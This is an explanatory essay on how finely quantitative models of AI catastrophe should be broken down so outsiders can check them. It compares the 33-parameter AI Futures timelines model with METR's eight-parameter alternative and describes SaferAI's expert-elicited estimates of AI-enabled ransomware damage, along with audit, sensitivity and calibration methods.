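# How Finely to Break Down Quantitative Models of AI Catastrophe So That They Can Be Checked

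## What granularity means and what an audit checks

A quantitative model of AI catastrophe is a set of explicit steps and numbers that turns assumptions about artificial intelligence into an estimate of how likely a disaster is, how much harm it would do, or how soon AI systems could cause one. Researchers build such models because these disasters have not happened, so there is no record from which to calculate their frequency. They must decide how finely to divide each model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI systems will take over AI research, has 33 input numbers. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a response from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has eight. The choice affects both the estimate and how much of it outsiders can check. Because the events have never occurred, outsiders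 can do little besides check the reasoning.

### Risk models and timelines models

A risk model estimates how likely a harm is and how large it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which sets out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. A hazard is a source of risk, such as an AI system that can write malicious software. The harm is the damage done when someone uses that software to attack a hospital or a bank. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) expresses risk as a product of three terms: how often someone starts a sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to finish, and how much harm results.

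A timelines model is a set of equations and numbers that estimates when AI will reach a stated capability. The AI Futures Project, for instance, estimates when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, its term for an AI system that could replace the entire coding staff of an AI company. The result is a date or a spread of dates, and the equations don't include harm. People who worry about catastrophe still read such models because a dangerous capability has to exist before it can do damage. But Touzet and colleagues insist that a capability is only a source of risk. In a case of misuse, somebody still has to acquire it, choose a target and get past the defences.

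Both kinds of model have the same four parts. The structure is which components the model has and how they combine. Parameters are the numbers the model needs as input, fixed by data or by judgement. Input data are the measurements or projections the author feeds in, and the code is the program that does the arithmetic. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, points out that modellers settle the structure before they estimate any parameter and find it difficult to revisit later.

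METR's eight-parameter model is small enough to illustrate all four. In its structure, research output depends on human labour and computing power, people work only on tasks that AI systems cannot yet do, and the share of automated tasks rises along an S-shaped curve as AI systems improve. One parameter sets the steepness of that curve. The input data are two projected series, one for computing power and one for labour. Labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. The code is in a separate notebook.

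A reviewer who varies only a model's parameters will miss some of the possible answers. In METR's model, automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, whatever values the eight parameters take. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so coding is fully automated at some level of capability. Better data on the eight parameters would not settle this disagreement, because it is about structure. The parameter values are a separate problem, since the AI Futures Project states that only some of its values are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

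### Three dimensions of granularity

Granularity is how finely a modeller divides a model. It has three dimensions: how many scenarios the model covers, how many steps each scenario has, and how many parameters describe each step.

An audit can check coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible disasters a model includes. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues combine kinds of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, with kinds of target and kinds of attack, which gives 560 possible combinations. They discard the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, and choose a small set to represent the rest. Adding detail to the chosen scenarios cannot make up for those left out. Jackson and colleagues report a concern from their workshop that a model covering a fraction of the possible disasters may give only a lower bound on the risk.

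The number of steps is a separate matter, and timelines models have steps too. METR treats coding and research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) as one ability. The AI Futures Model treats them as two, which by METR's count adds about six parameters.

One probability may be enough to describe a step, but Murray and colleagues ask for much more. For each parameter, they ask every expert for four numbers at each of about five levels of AI capability: a best guess, a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, and a confidence that the true value lies between those two. Each expert therefore gives about twenty numbers for a single parameter in a single scenario.

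The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to its granularity. A model can have thirty parameters because it assigns one crude probability to each of thirty scenarios, or because it splits a single scenario into thirty steps and leaves out every other disaster.

### One estimate at three levels of detail

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the yearly chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage. All the figures in this example are invented.

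In the coarsest version, the analyst makes a single judgement that the chance is 2% a year. This is a direct estimate. A reviewer can ask how the analyst arrived at it and compare it with other people's estimates, but it has no parts to examine.

The next version uses decomposition: the analyst estimates the parts of the quantity and combines them. There are 5 serious attempts a year, each has a 0.21 chance of success, and 2% of successes cost more than $1 billion:

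5 × 0.21 × 0.02 = 0.021, or about 2% a year.

(Strictly, 0.021 is the expected number of such attacks in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is 2.08%, and for numbers this small the difference does not matter.) A reviewer can ask what makes an attempt "serious" and whether incident records show anything like five a year. Loss records might support or undermine the claim that one success in fifty causes enormous damage. The breakdown can also reveal disagreements about how frequent and how damaging attacks are. A second analyst who expects one attempt a year, with the same 0.21 chance of success but a 10% chance that a success causes enormous damage, also gets 2.1%. A reviewer who saw only the direct estimates would have thought that the two analysts agreed.

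In the finest version, the analyst splits the 0.21 into seven steps: study the target, build the malware, get into the network, gain administrator rights, spread to other machines, avoid detection, and set off the damage. Each step has a 0.8 chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded. The seven chances multiply to 0.2097, so the estimate is still about 2% a year.

Splitting the 0.21 into seven steps lets the reviewer ask questions that could not arise while it was a single number. These include whether an attacker needs all seven steps or can buy the malware ready-made, which steps an AI system makes easier, and whether there is a test that measures its skill at them. The reviewer can also check whether the analyst estimated each 0.8 on the condition that the earlier steps had succeeded, and whether the analyst forgot a step. An eighth step at 0.8 would lower the answer to 1.7%.

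More questions do not mean more evidence, however. An analyst who started with 0.21 and then chose seven probabilities of 0.8 because they multiply to that figure has learned nothing about cyberattacks. Touzet and colleagues warn of a bias towards numerical indicators, especially precise-looking ones, even when their accuracy is doubtful, and a table of seven probabilities is more likely to trigger that bias than a round 2%.

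### Where the numbers come from and how far they move the result

Data rarely cover every parameter, so modellers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from specialists. In the version Murray and colleagues use, the experts first make estimates alone, then discuss them as a group and revise them. The modellers then combine the revised estimates.

The experts are often asked to estimate uplift, which is how much AI assistance raises a person's or group's output or chance of success. If novices get into a test network 10% of the time unaided and 30% of the time with an AI system, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of three. Timelines models more often use an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need. The AI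 Futures Project extends the past trend in time horizons to estimate when coding will need no humans.

Most inputs are ranges, so a single run with the best guesses doesn't show how much the result could vary. A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model many times, drawing inputs at random from their ranges each time, and produces a range of results. In the cyberattack example, one run might use 3 attempts and a 0.3 chance of success, and the next might use 8 attempts and a 0.1 chance.

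Sensitivity analysis measures how far the result moves when the inputs change, one at a time or together. Raising one of the seven steps from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the yearly chance from 2.1% to 2.4%. Raising all seven lifts it to 4.8%. Real models can be far more sensitive than this to one number. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems choose experiments, estimated that research taste doubles with every 4.6 points on an index of general capability, compared with roughly 8 in one AI Futures Model author's settings. Replacing that author's figure with the new estimate raised the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes AI progress accelerate from 51% to 88%.

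### The four tasks of an audit

An audit is a check by someone other than the author. Its four tasks are to reproduce the result, trace it to evidence, challenge it and test it. Other fields have long practiced all four, and much of the useful guidance comes from banking and government.

The National Academies' *New report examines reproducibility and replicability in science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. For a Monte Carlo simulation, "consistent" cannot mean identical, because the draws are random. Reproducing a result catches only arithmetic mistakes and undocumented adjustments. It does not test whether the inputs are right. For example, 5 × 0.21 × 0.02 equals 0.021 even if the true number of attacks is not 5.

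Tracing means following each number back to its source. In Britain, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) asks analysts to keep a log that describes every assumption, quantifies its effect and reliability, and records who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. With such a log, a reader could trace the figure of 5 attempts a year to either a set of incident reports or a named person's judgement on a given date. Jackson and colleagues add that when a much stronger AI system comes out, the people who maintain the model can use the log to see which assumptions have probably expired.

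Challenging a model means questioning it, including its structure. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for banks, calls this "effective challenge" and requires the people who do it to have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. People can easily have the expertise and independence but lack the standing. Independence is a particular worry in AI, where few people know the subject and many of them work with the companies that build the systems. Jackson and colleagues' workshop concluded that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit that developer.

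Challengers also need enough published detail to examine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review of AI companies' safety policies, gave one company half marks for its use and publication of risk models. The company had listed its threat scenarios, but the reviewers also wanted the causal pathways, with sensitive details removed, so that experts could scrutinise them.

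Murray and colleagues ran a small experiment on whether a reviewer can catch bad estimates. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the written reasons. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can spot a bad number when it is presented separately with its reasons, though the experiment had only one reviewer in one field. It also had no comparison in which the expert saw only an overall figure, so we don't know whether the expert would have missed the same errors in a coarser model.

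The last task is to test the model against real events, which the Federal Reserve calls "outcomes analysis". This can be done by comparing the model's output with what later happened, or by running a backcast, which means starting the model from an earlier date and checking whether it reproduces the known past. According to the Federal Reserve's guidance, such comparisons help to evaluate expert judgement where a model relies on it heavily. Models of AI catastrophe rely on expert judgement very heavily, but there are almost no outcomes to compare them with.

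### Why nobody can score a catastrophe forecast directly

A forecaster is well calibrated when her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. If it rains on only 40, her probabilities were too high, and anyone with a rain gauge can verify this.

The method needs many forecasts with known outcomes. Suppose one model gives a 2% annual chance of a billion-dollar AI-enabled attack and another gives 0.2%. The probability of ten years without an attack is 82% under the first model and 98% under the second, so ten quiet years would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.2, although the estimates differ tenfold. Those years also wouldn't be ten trials of the same thing, because AI systems and defences would have changed in the meantime. A single attack would be much more informative, but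 the purpose of the model is to prevent one. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a model is valid without outcomes, yet the models exist so that nobody has to wait for them. They add that near misses, which might have served as a substitute, are poorly documented.

The absence of disasters provides some information about risk. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. Auditors can also test parts of a model even when they cannot test the whole. A trial could check one of the seven 0.8s by measuring how often people with an AI system break into a practice network, although no trial could check the 2%.

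Timelines models are somewhat easier to check, because the forecast date eventually arrives. But each milestone happens only once, and a single correct or incorrect forecast is little evidence of how well calibrated a model is. Backcasting does not help much either. METR would like to run its model on the years before 2026 but thinks this is probably not feasible, because the model mainly describes automation and AI systems automated very little before 2025.

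### Three views and four questions

With so little to test against, modellers disagree about how much detail is worth having. Some favour detailed models, including the AI Futures Project, which argues that forecasters weigh many considerations anyway and do better to write them down than to combine them in their heads. Others want few parameters because they see each added one as another guess. METR objects that complex models are harder to understand and more sensitive to their assumptions. Jackson and colleagues found growing support at their workshop for a third view, that no single model is enough and the field should compare several built at different levels of detail.

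The first two camps can each find support in the same model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, praises Davidson's model of how fast AI would advance beyond human level for making its assumptions explicit. The review also finds that the parameters this model adds are uncertain and dominate its output.

The three views differ on four questions. Does splitting a quantity into parts change the estimate, even without new information? Does it make estimates more accurate and better calibrated? How much of a detailed model can an outside reviewer check with limited time and access? And what goes wrong when one organisation builds a model and another has to rely on it, as regulators increasingly must?

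## The case for detail in forecasting when capabilities arrive

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters by the count of Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who wrote the eight-parameter alternative. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their coauthors started from a single trend line and added every factor they thought could change the trend. They also looked at several quicker ways of forecasting advanced AI and found that each left something out.

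### Quicker ways to get a date

The quickest way to forecast when AI capabilities will arrive is to ask experts. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything) was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether the question gave a year and asked for the chance of reaching a milestone by then, or gave a chance and asked for the year. The project infers that most experts haven't thought much about the subject.

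Revenue forecasts at least rest on company accounts. In late 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But every earlier technology sector that grew fast eventually levelled off, and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI. Lifland adds that start-ups' growth usually slows as they get bigger. To predict when AI revenue growth will slow, a forecaster needs a view of what AI systems will be able to do, so a revenue forecast still depends on a capability forecast.

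Other forecasters estimated the computing power of the human brain and when machines would match it. Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a brain rather than run one, and her median forecast was 2050. The AI Futures Project thinks the method has a surprisingly good record compared with what most people were saying at the time. By 2025, though, the project preferred evidence about what AI systems can do to comparisons with the brain.

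METR (2026) estimates that AI time horizons double every six to seven months over the long run. Extending that trend in a straight line gives a time horizon of one month of human work in 2030. The AI Futures Project lists three things that could make the trend depart from a straight line: growth in computing power and staff may slow down, AI systems may speed up AI research, and each doubling may be easier than the last. A straight-line forecast assumes that these effects roughly cancel out.

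One reader of the model's announcement defended the bet by pointing to computer chips, whose progress tracks the calendar more closely than it tracks investment. A forecaster in 1990 who added a term for investment might have done worse than one who simply extended the trend line. The reply was that if a massive change in investment would break a trend, a moderate change should shift it somewhat. That seems right for AI, where the model's authors see a significant chance that limits on chips, money and energy will soon slow growth.

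### Automating coding

The model measures AI progress in effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

This is the computing power that today's training methods would need to produce an AI system as good as the best one at a given date.

To estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, the authors first convert METR's trend in time horizon by date into a trend in time horizon by effective compute. They then extend the new curve to the horizon they think the milestone requires, and read off the effective compute needed to reach it. The model doesn't use time horizons anywhere else. Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

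The paper then models the share of coding tasks that AI systems can do as an S-shaped curve that reaches 100% at the required effective compute. The curve's steepness is set to match the paper's estimate of uplift at the end of 2025, which was that having AI systems was like having 1.8 times as many engineers.

Human coders work on whatever remains. The authors assume that one coding task is a poor substitute for another, so the unautomated tasks hold up the rest. If AI systems do a share f of the tasks, fast enough never to cause a delay, the default settings imply:

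coding labour = human coders × (1 − f)^(−1.5)

In the AI Futures Project's model, each coder does the work of about 32 at 90% automation. The figure is 10 in Kwa's model, which allows no substitution between tasks. The AI Futures Project then reduces the 32 to 5.6, roughly its square root, because many coders working in parallel are less useful than one working many times faster.

Faster coding helps research by letting a company run more experiments, but experiments also need computing power. The model combines the two, each after an allowance for diminishing returns:

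experiments = [a × computing^r + (1 − a) × coding^r]^(1/r)

Here a is the weight on computing power, and r is about −0.155. Because r is negative, there is a limit to how many experiments can be run, even with unlimited coding. The speed of research at that limit is also a parameter, and the model's 90% range for it is 2 to 201 times the present rate.

Of these inputs, only METR's horizons and the past growth of computing power are measurements. Future computing power and staff are projections. The uplift, the ceiling and the horizon required for an Automated Coder are judgements, and estimates of the required horizon vary enormously. Lifland's median is about 125 years of human work, while Kokotajlo has asked whether one month might be enough or whether it would take 100 years.

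### Automating research taste

A company with unlimited coding would still have to choose which experiments to run. The authors therefore treat research taste as a multiplier:

research effort = taste × experiments

The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, which means they get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. Taste is lognormally distributed, so each standard deviation of ability multiplies it by the same factor. An AI system's taste rises as effective compute grows.

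The company replaces any researcher whose research taste is worse than the AI system's, and the model averages the taste of those who remain. The average rises slowly while AI systems replace only the weakest researchers, then quickly once everyone relies on the AI systems' judgement. This stage ends when an AI system, called the Superhuman AI Researcher, matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all human researchers obsolete.

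How long that takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI systems' taste already is when the Automated Coder arrives, and how fast it improves. The evidence for the last two is thin. The authors estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures. For the human scale they used a survey with 12 respondents, which they advised readers to take with a huge grain of salt. The answers were consistent with the constant multiplier, at least between the median researcher and the best. There is no one to survey beyond the human range, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas 50 times better, which is roughly what the curve implies before the model's upper limits take effect.

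### Acceleration once human researchers are obsolete

The last stage depends on whether better AI systems improve AI faster than the remaining problems get harder. The model uses a standard relation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. This effect is counteracted by m, the number of times taste doubles each time effective compute doubles.

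Suppose computing power and coding stay fixed and only taste improves. Taste is then proportional to software efficiency raised to the power m, so the growth rate is proportional to software efficiency raised to the power m − β. If m is larger than β, growth keeps speeding up, which the authors call a taste-only singularity. Each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before.

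With Lifland's median values, 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, that comes to 1.2. Each doubling therefore takes about 20% longer than the last, and improvements in taste alone do not produce runaway growth. If the two values were swapped, each doubling would take 14% less time than the last. The inputs are uncertain enough that either case is possible, and the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings.

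Computing power also grows in the full model, so some runs without a taste-only singularity still reach superintelligence quickly. Superintelligence here means an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median run takes about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Some runs take months, and in others the acceleration fades until more computing power becomes available.

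The model gives a 43% chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder. Lifland raises this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo also trusts the model less on the speed of this period than on the date of the Automated Coder. This period most needs the extra detail, yet they think the model's 33 parameters leave out something important about it.

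### Why the authors want all these parts

The strongest argument for detail is that some questions can't be answered without it. Kwa acknowledges this in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His model has no separate term for research taste, so it forecasts when AI research becomes automated but not how fast AI advances afterwards. He writes that progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

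A forecast of that period needs some term for how research improves once AI systems are doing it, but it may not need the AI Futures Project's particular treatment of taste. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates the same acceleration with three key parameters.

Detail also helps people find the source of a disagreement. An early reader changed a setting from 0.90 to 1.00 to make doublings of the time horizon harder. The gap between the Automated Coder and superintelligence grew from 2.7 years to more than four, which surprised him because time horizons should matter only before the Automated Coder arrives. One of the developers suspected that the gap grew because the Automated Coder arrived later, when computing power grows more slowly. To test this, he changed the reader's setting to 0.99, which put the Automated Coder in January 2040, then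 restored it and used a different setting to delay the Automated Coder to December 2039. In both runs, superintelligence followed four years and two months later, as he had expected. He later remembered that the reader's setting could also affect the gap through the steepness of the automation curve, but thought this effect was probably smaller.

Readers can also put in their own values using the model's website, which has sliders for the parameters and switches that turn some features off. A sceptic can make the time horizon grow at a constant or slowing rate. Researchers can also use new evidence to update one part of the model without changing the rest, as when the *TasteVal* estimate replaced one author's guess.

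The AI Futures Project gives another argument from its own experience. Better modelling, mostly of how automation speeds up research, moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later than in its earlier AI 2027 model, a bigger change than new data had produced. That is a good reason to model carefully, but a structure that was once wrong by several years may be wrong again. Partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes, Lifland puts his own median at mid 2032, later than the model's late 2030.

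A pseudonymous critic, titotal, thought the earlier model was too complicated. Lifland disagreed, arguing that forecasters should make their best guess about how each relevant factor affects the result. AI Futures Project does acknowledge, in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, that some of titotal's points were useful in building the new model.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the AI 2027 scenario, Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, while detailed ones give people a specific hypothesis to argue with. He also described a problem with writing detailed stories. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of some very strange event. A writer who picks the likeliest outcome every month will never include one, yet the chance of at least one over five years is 84%. A story has to follow a single path, but the AI Futures Model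 can avoid this problem because a Monte Carlo simulation draws unlikely values in proportion to their probability.

### Which parameters dominate

The authors' sensitivity analysis shows that a few of the 33 parameters have most of the influence on the forecasts. The three that most affect the date of the Automated Coder all concern time horizons: the present doubling time, the horizon the milestone requires, and how the difficulty of each doubling compares with the last. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI systems' taste improves with effective compute. Several other parameters could stretch that period beyond six and a half years, including the ceiling on research with unlimited coding, the gap between median and top researchers, and the taste of the first Automated Coder.

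Lifland's team gave the five most influential parameters the main sliders on the website. The other 28 are still worth including, because the team found out which parameters mattered by including them all, and the ranking changes with the question. For example, the rate at which taste improves is not among the leading influences on the date of the Automated Coder, but it dominates what happens after that date.

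### The doubling difficulty growth factor

The most contested of the 33 is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how the effective compute needed for each doubling of the time horizon compares with the amount needed for the previous one. If the factor is 1, every doubling is equally hard and the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. If it is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less than the last, and if it is above 1, each takes more.

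A simplified version of the model shows why this factor matters so much. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour, the first doubling takes 5.5 months (Lifland's median), each later doubling takes g times as long as the one before, and effective compute grows at a steady pace. Then n doublings take 5.5 × (1 − gⁿ) ÷ (1 − g) months. A horizon of one working month is about 7.4 doublings away, and one of 130 working years is 18 doublings away.

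| Growth factor | Years to a one-month horizon | Years to a 130-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 1.00 | 3.4 | 8.3 |
| 1.05 | 4.0 | 12.9 |

The factor hardly matters if a one-month horizon is enough to replace a coding staff, but it determines the forecast if the required horizon is more than a century. With a factor of 0.9, the formula never exceeds 55 months however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite in under five years.

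The authors favour a factor below 1 because they expect AI systems eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length, and an exponential curve never reaches that point. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* draws an analogy with people, for whom longer tasks do not seem to require more intelligence. Someone who can write a short book, for example, does not need to be a genius to write a long one. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about AI systems. If one can reliably do tasks that take a professional ten years, he finds it hard to believe that it would need four more doublings to manage tasks that take 160 years.

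He is more cautious about the data. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, as his view would predict, but so have scores on other benchmarks that nobody expects to accelerate. He thinks the more likely cause is that companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, a kind of training they cannot keep expanding at that rate.

Kwa objects that this single parameter can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can estimate it precisely, because time horizons are so poorly defined at the lengths that matter. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's AI system Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A three-year horizon is also ambiguous, which is a worse problem than noise. As METR points out, it could mean that an AI system does a three-year project with the same feedback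 a manager would give a human, or that it does the whole job alone. METR's tasks include no back-and-forth with a person, so they can't be used to decide between these meanings.

The size of the change also depends on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's settings, a factor of 1 delays the Automated Coder by only five years, from 2029 to 2034. One possible reason is that his required horizon is shorter than Lifland's, as the table shows.

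One commenter replied that Kwa was treating a wide range as a defect, when a good model should give a wide range if the world is that uncertain, and that removing the parameter only hides the uncertainty in the model's structure. The commenter is right about the width of the range. Kwa's own model rules out this kind of acceleration by assumption, and he acknowledges that his overall view is less certain than the model's output. But with so little data on the factor, the probability of any particular year within the wide range comes largely from the authors' guess about one number, which the reply doesn't address.

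Another reader questioned whether the factor belongs in the forecast at all. If long tasks turn out to be easier for AI systems than expected, the horizon will pass 125 years sooner. That is a fact about the measuring scale, and it brings the Automated Coder closer only if the ability to replace a coding staff increases with the horizon. Lifland answered that a very long horizon is direct evidence of that ability. His answer is persuasive if a 125-year task has a clear meaning, but METR doubts that it does.

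Kwa would rather measure uplift directly, and he tried to show that even rough figures narrow the range. He supposed that AI systems automated at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. An S-curve through those points reaches 95% at a horizon of about 14 years, well below Lifland's 125, and puts the milestone before about 2045 even if doublings never get easier. This moves the late end of the range only a few years earlier, and it relies on guesses about uplift. Lifland doubted that uplift data would give much tighter estimates, though he and Kwa agreed in conversation that it could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026. By the middle of that year, the AI Futures Project was describing its "original" model as the one that had relied on time horizons. Its forecast had hardly changed, but it reported somewhat more confidence in it.

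## The case for detail in estimating harm from misuse

The AI Futures Project could start from a measured trend, but nobody has a comparable trend for the harm people do with AI systems. Anyone modelling misuse therefore has to build an estimate from scattered evidence about attackers, targets and losses. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, did this for cyberattacks in December 2025, inspired by nuclear safety studies. Murray and colleagues described the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to nine kinds of attack.

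SaferAI objects to how AI companies manage risk now. A company usually sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, tests its AI systems against it, and adds safeguards if one of them crosses it. The company doesn't estimate harm at any step, so it can't say how much harm a safeguard prevents. Aviation regulators do use a measure of harm. In the United States, failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. SaferAI wants estimates of harm from AI misuse that a regulator could compare with a limit in the same way.

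### Choosing scenarios and splitting them

The method has six steps, and the first narrows down the possible combinations of attacker, target and attack. The team dropped implausible combinations and favoured kinds of attack that had happened before and that AI seemed likely to make worse. Four cybersecurity experts helped to refine the list. The nine remaining combinations range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that steals weapons designs, and the team measures the harm from all of them in dollars. Two pairs differ mainly in the size of the target, so that the team could check whether AI lets attackers take on bigger victims. The results showed no clear sign of this for ransomware and were mixed for attacks on electricity networks.

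The second step splits each scenario into four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The number of attackers and the number of their attempts are separate parameters because AI could draw in new criminals or make existing ones faster. To split the chance of success into steps, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 categories, such as getting into a network or spreading to other machines. A category becomes a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack. In the scenario of ransomware against a small company, 11 of the 14 qualify. The team left out hiding from defences, for example, because it is already included in the other steps. They added a twelfth step for whether the victim pays. The 12 steps, the number of attackers, their attempts, and separate figures for ransom and recovery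 costs make up this model's 16 parameters.

The model could have had many more steps. The team considered mapping every route through a typical company network, but networks differ, there is little data at that level, and experts would have had to answer an unmanageable number of questions. Murray and colleagues favour detail, but they advise modellers to stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate it, or when choosing the sub-steps would add more error than letting the expert judge the whole. They stop early for attacks by states, whose methods are often unknown.

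### The baseline without AI

The third step is to estimate the damage when attackers get little or no help from AI. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 "affiliates", the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by larger operators. They assumed that roughly 200 of these are organised groups of about ten people. Of those, they took 40% to attack companies of the right size, 40% of the remainder to both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of what was left to use the scenario's way in. That leaves about ten groups:

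10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Every number in this chain can be challenged. The team estimated a group's yearly attempts at 150 from its working capacity, 350 from past successes and 400 from the income it needs, and chose 200. The second 40% is shakier, because other sources the team cites put data theft at 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, although some of those cases may involve no encryption. Using 83% would double both the number of groups and the damage. The team's own range for the number of groups is 1 to 40.

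The parts also allow a check that a direct estimate would not. The same parameters imply that the ten groups collect about $20 million a year in ransoms, which scales up to $600 million worldwide for the estimated 3,000 people in the business. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the total for 2024 at $813 million. This gives some support to the ransom estimate, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage. The rest is recovery costs, for which the team relied on a survey by a security company.

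### Benchmarks as risk indicators

The fourth step is to find measurements that indicate how much an AI system would help. SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. Trials that compare people with and without AI assistance would be better evidence, but they are expensive, they go out of date with each new AI system, and nobody can run a realistic one for state espionage. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and experts can also reason about a score that no AI system has reached yet.

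The team looked at 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system for grading. It kept two: Cybench, which consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team then paired each parameter with the benchmark that had more relevant tasks, but the fit is sometimes poor. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on. For the chance that a victim pays a ransom, the team chose Cybench because some of its tasks involve cryptography. It doubts that the size of the ransom has much to do with either benchmark.

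To turn a score into an input for the model, the team ranks the tasks from easiest to hardest and describes an AI system by the hardest one it can do. But AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best one on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. The team added these ranks to get 113, then added up the ranks from the easiest task onward, stopping before the total passed 113. That gave the first 14 tasks. The model therefore treats this AI system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

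### Human experts and simulated ones

In the fifth step, experts estimate how each level of AI capability would change each parameter. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They covered only the model of ransomware against small companies, and they had not designed its structure. For a typical question, they supposed that a certain task was the hardest an AI system could reliably do, then estimated the attackers' chance of succeeding at one step with that system's help. To save time, the team didn't ask about steps with a baseline chance of 85% or more, which left ten parameters. Each parameter required twenty numbers, so each expert had to give 200 in each of two rounds, and the process can take up to a month of part-time work.

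The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI system in the question became more capable. This is partly because a chance cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no ceiling. But the experts also disagreed on substance. Some expected AI to bring new ransomware groups into the market. Others thought that the main barrier was getting accepted as an affiliate, for which one operator had demanded a deposit, and that technical help would not change this. Many found it hard to infer anything from a hacking test about whether more victims would pay.

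The individual answers also help in judging the experts. An expert whose estimates are far from everyone else's should be less sure of them and give wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged 0.38, but it was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another, so some outliers were confident. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for one parameter at all five levels of AI capability. With only nine experts, such mistakes noticeably affect the result.

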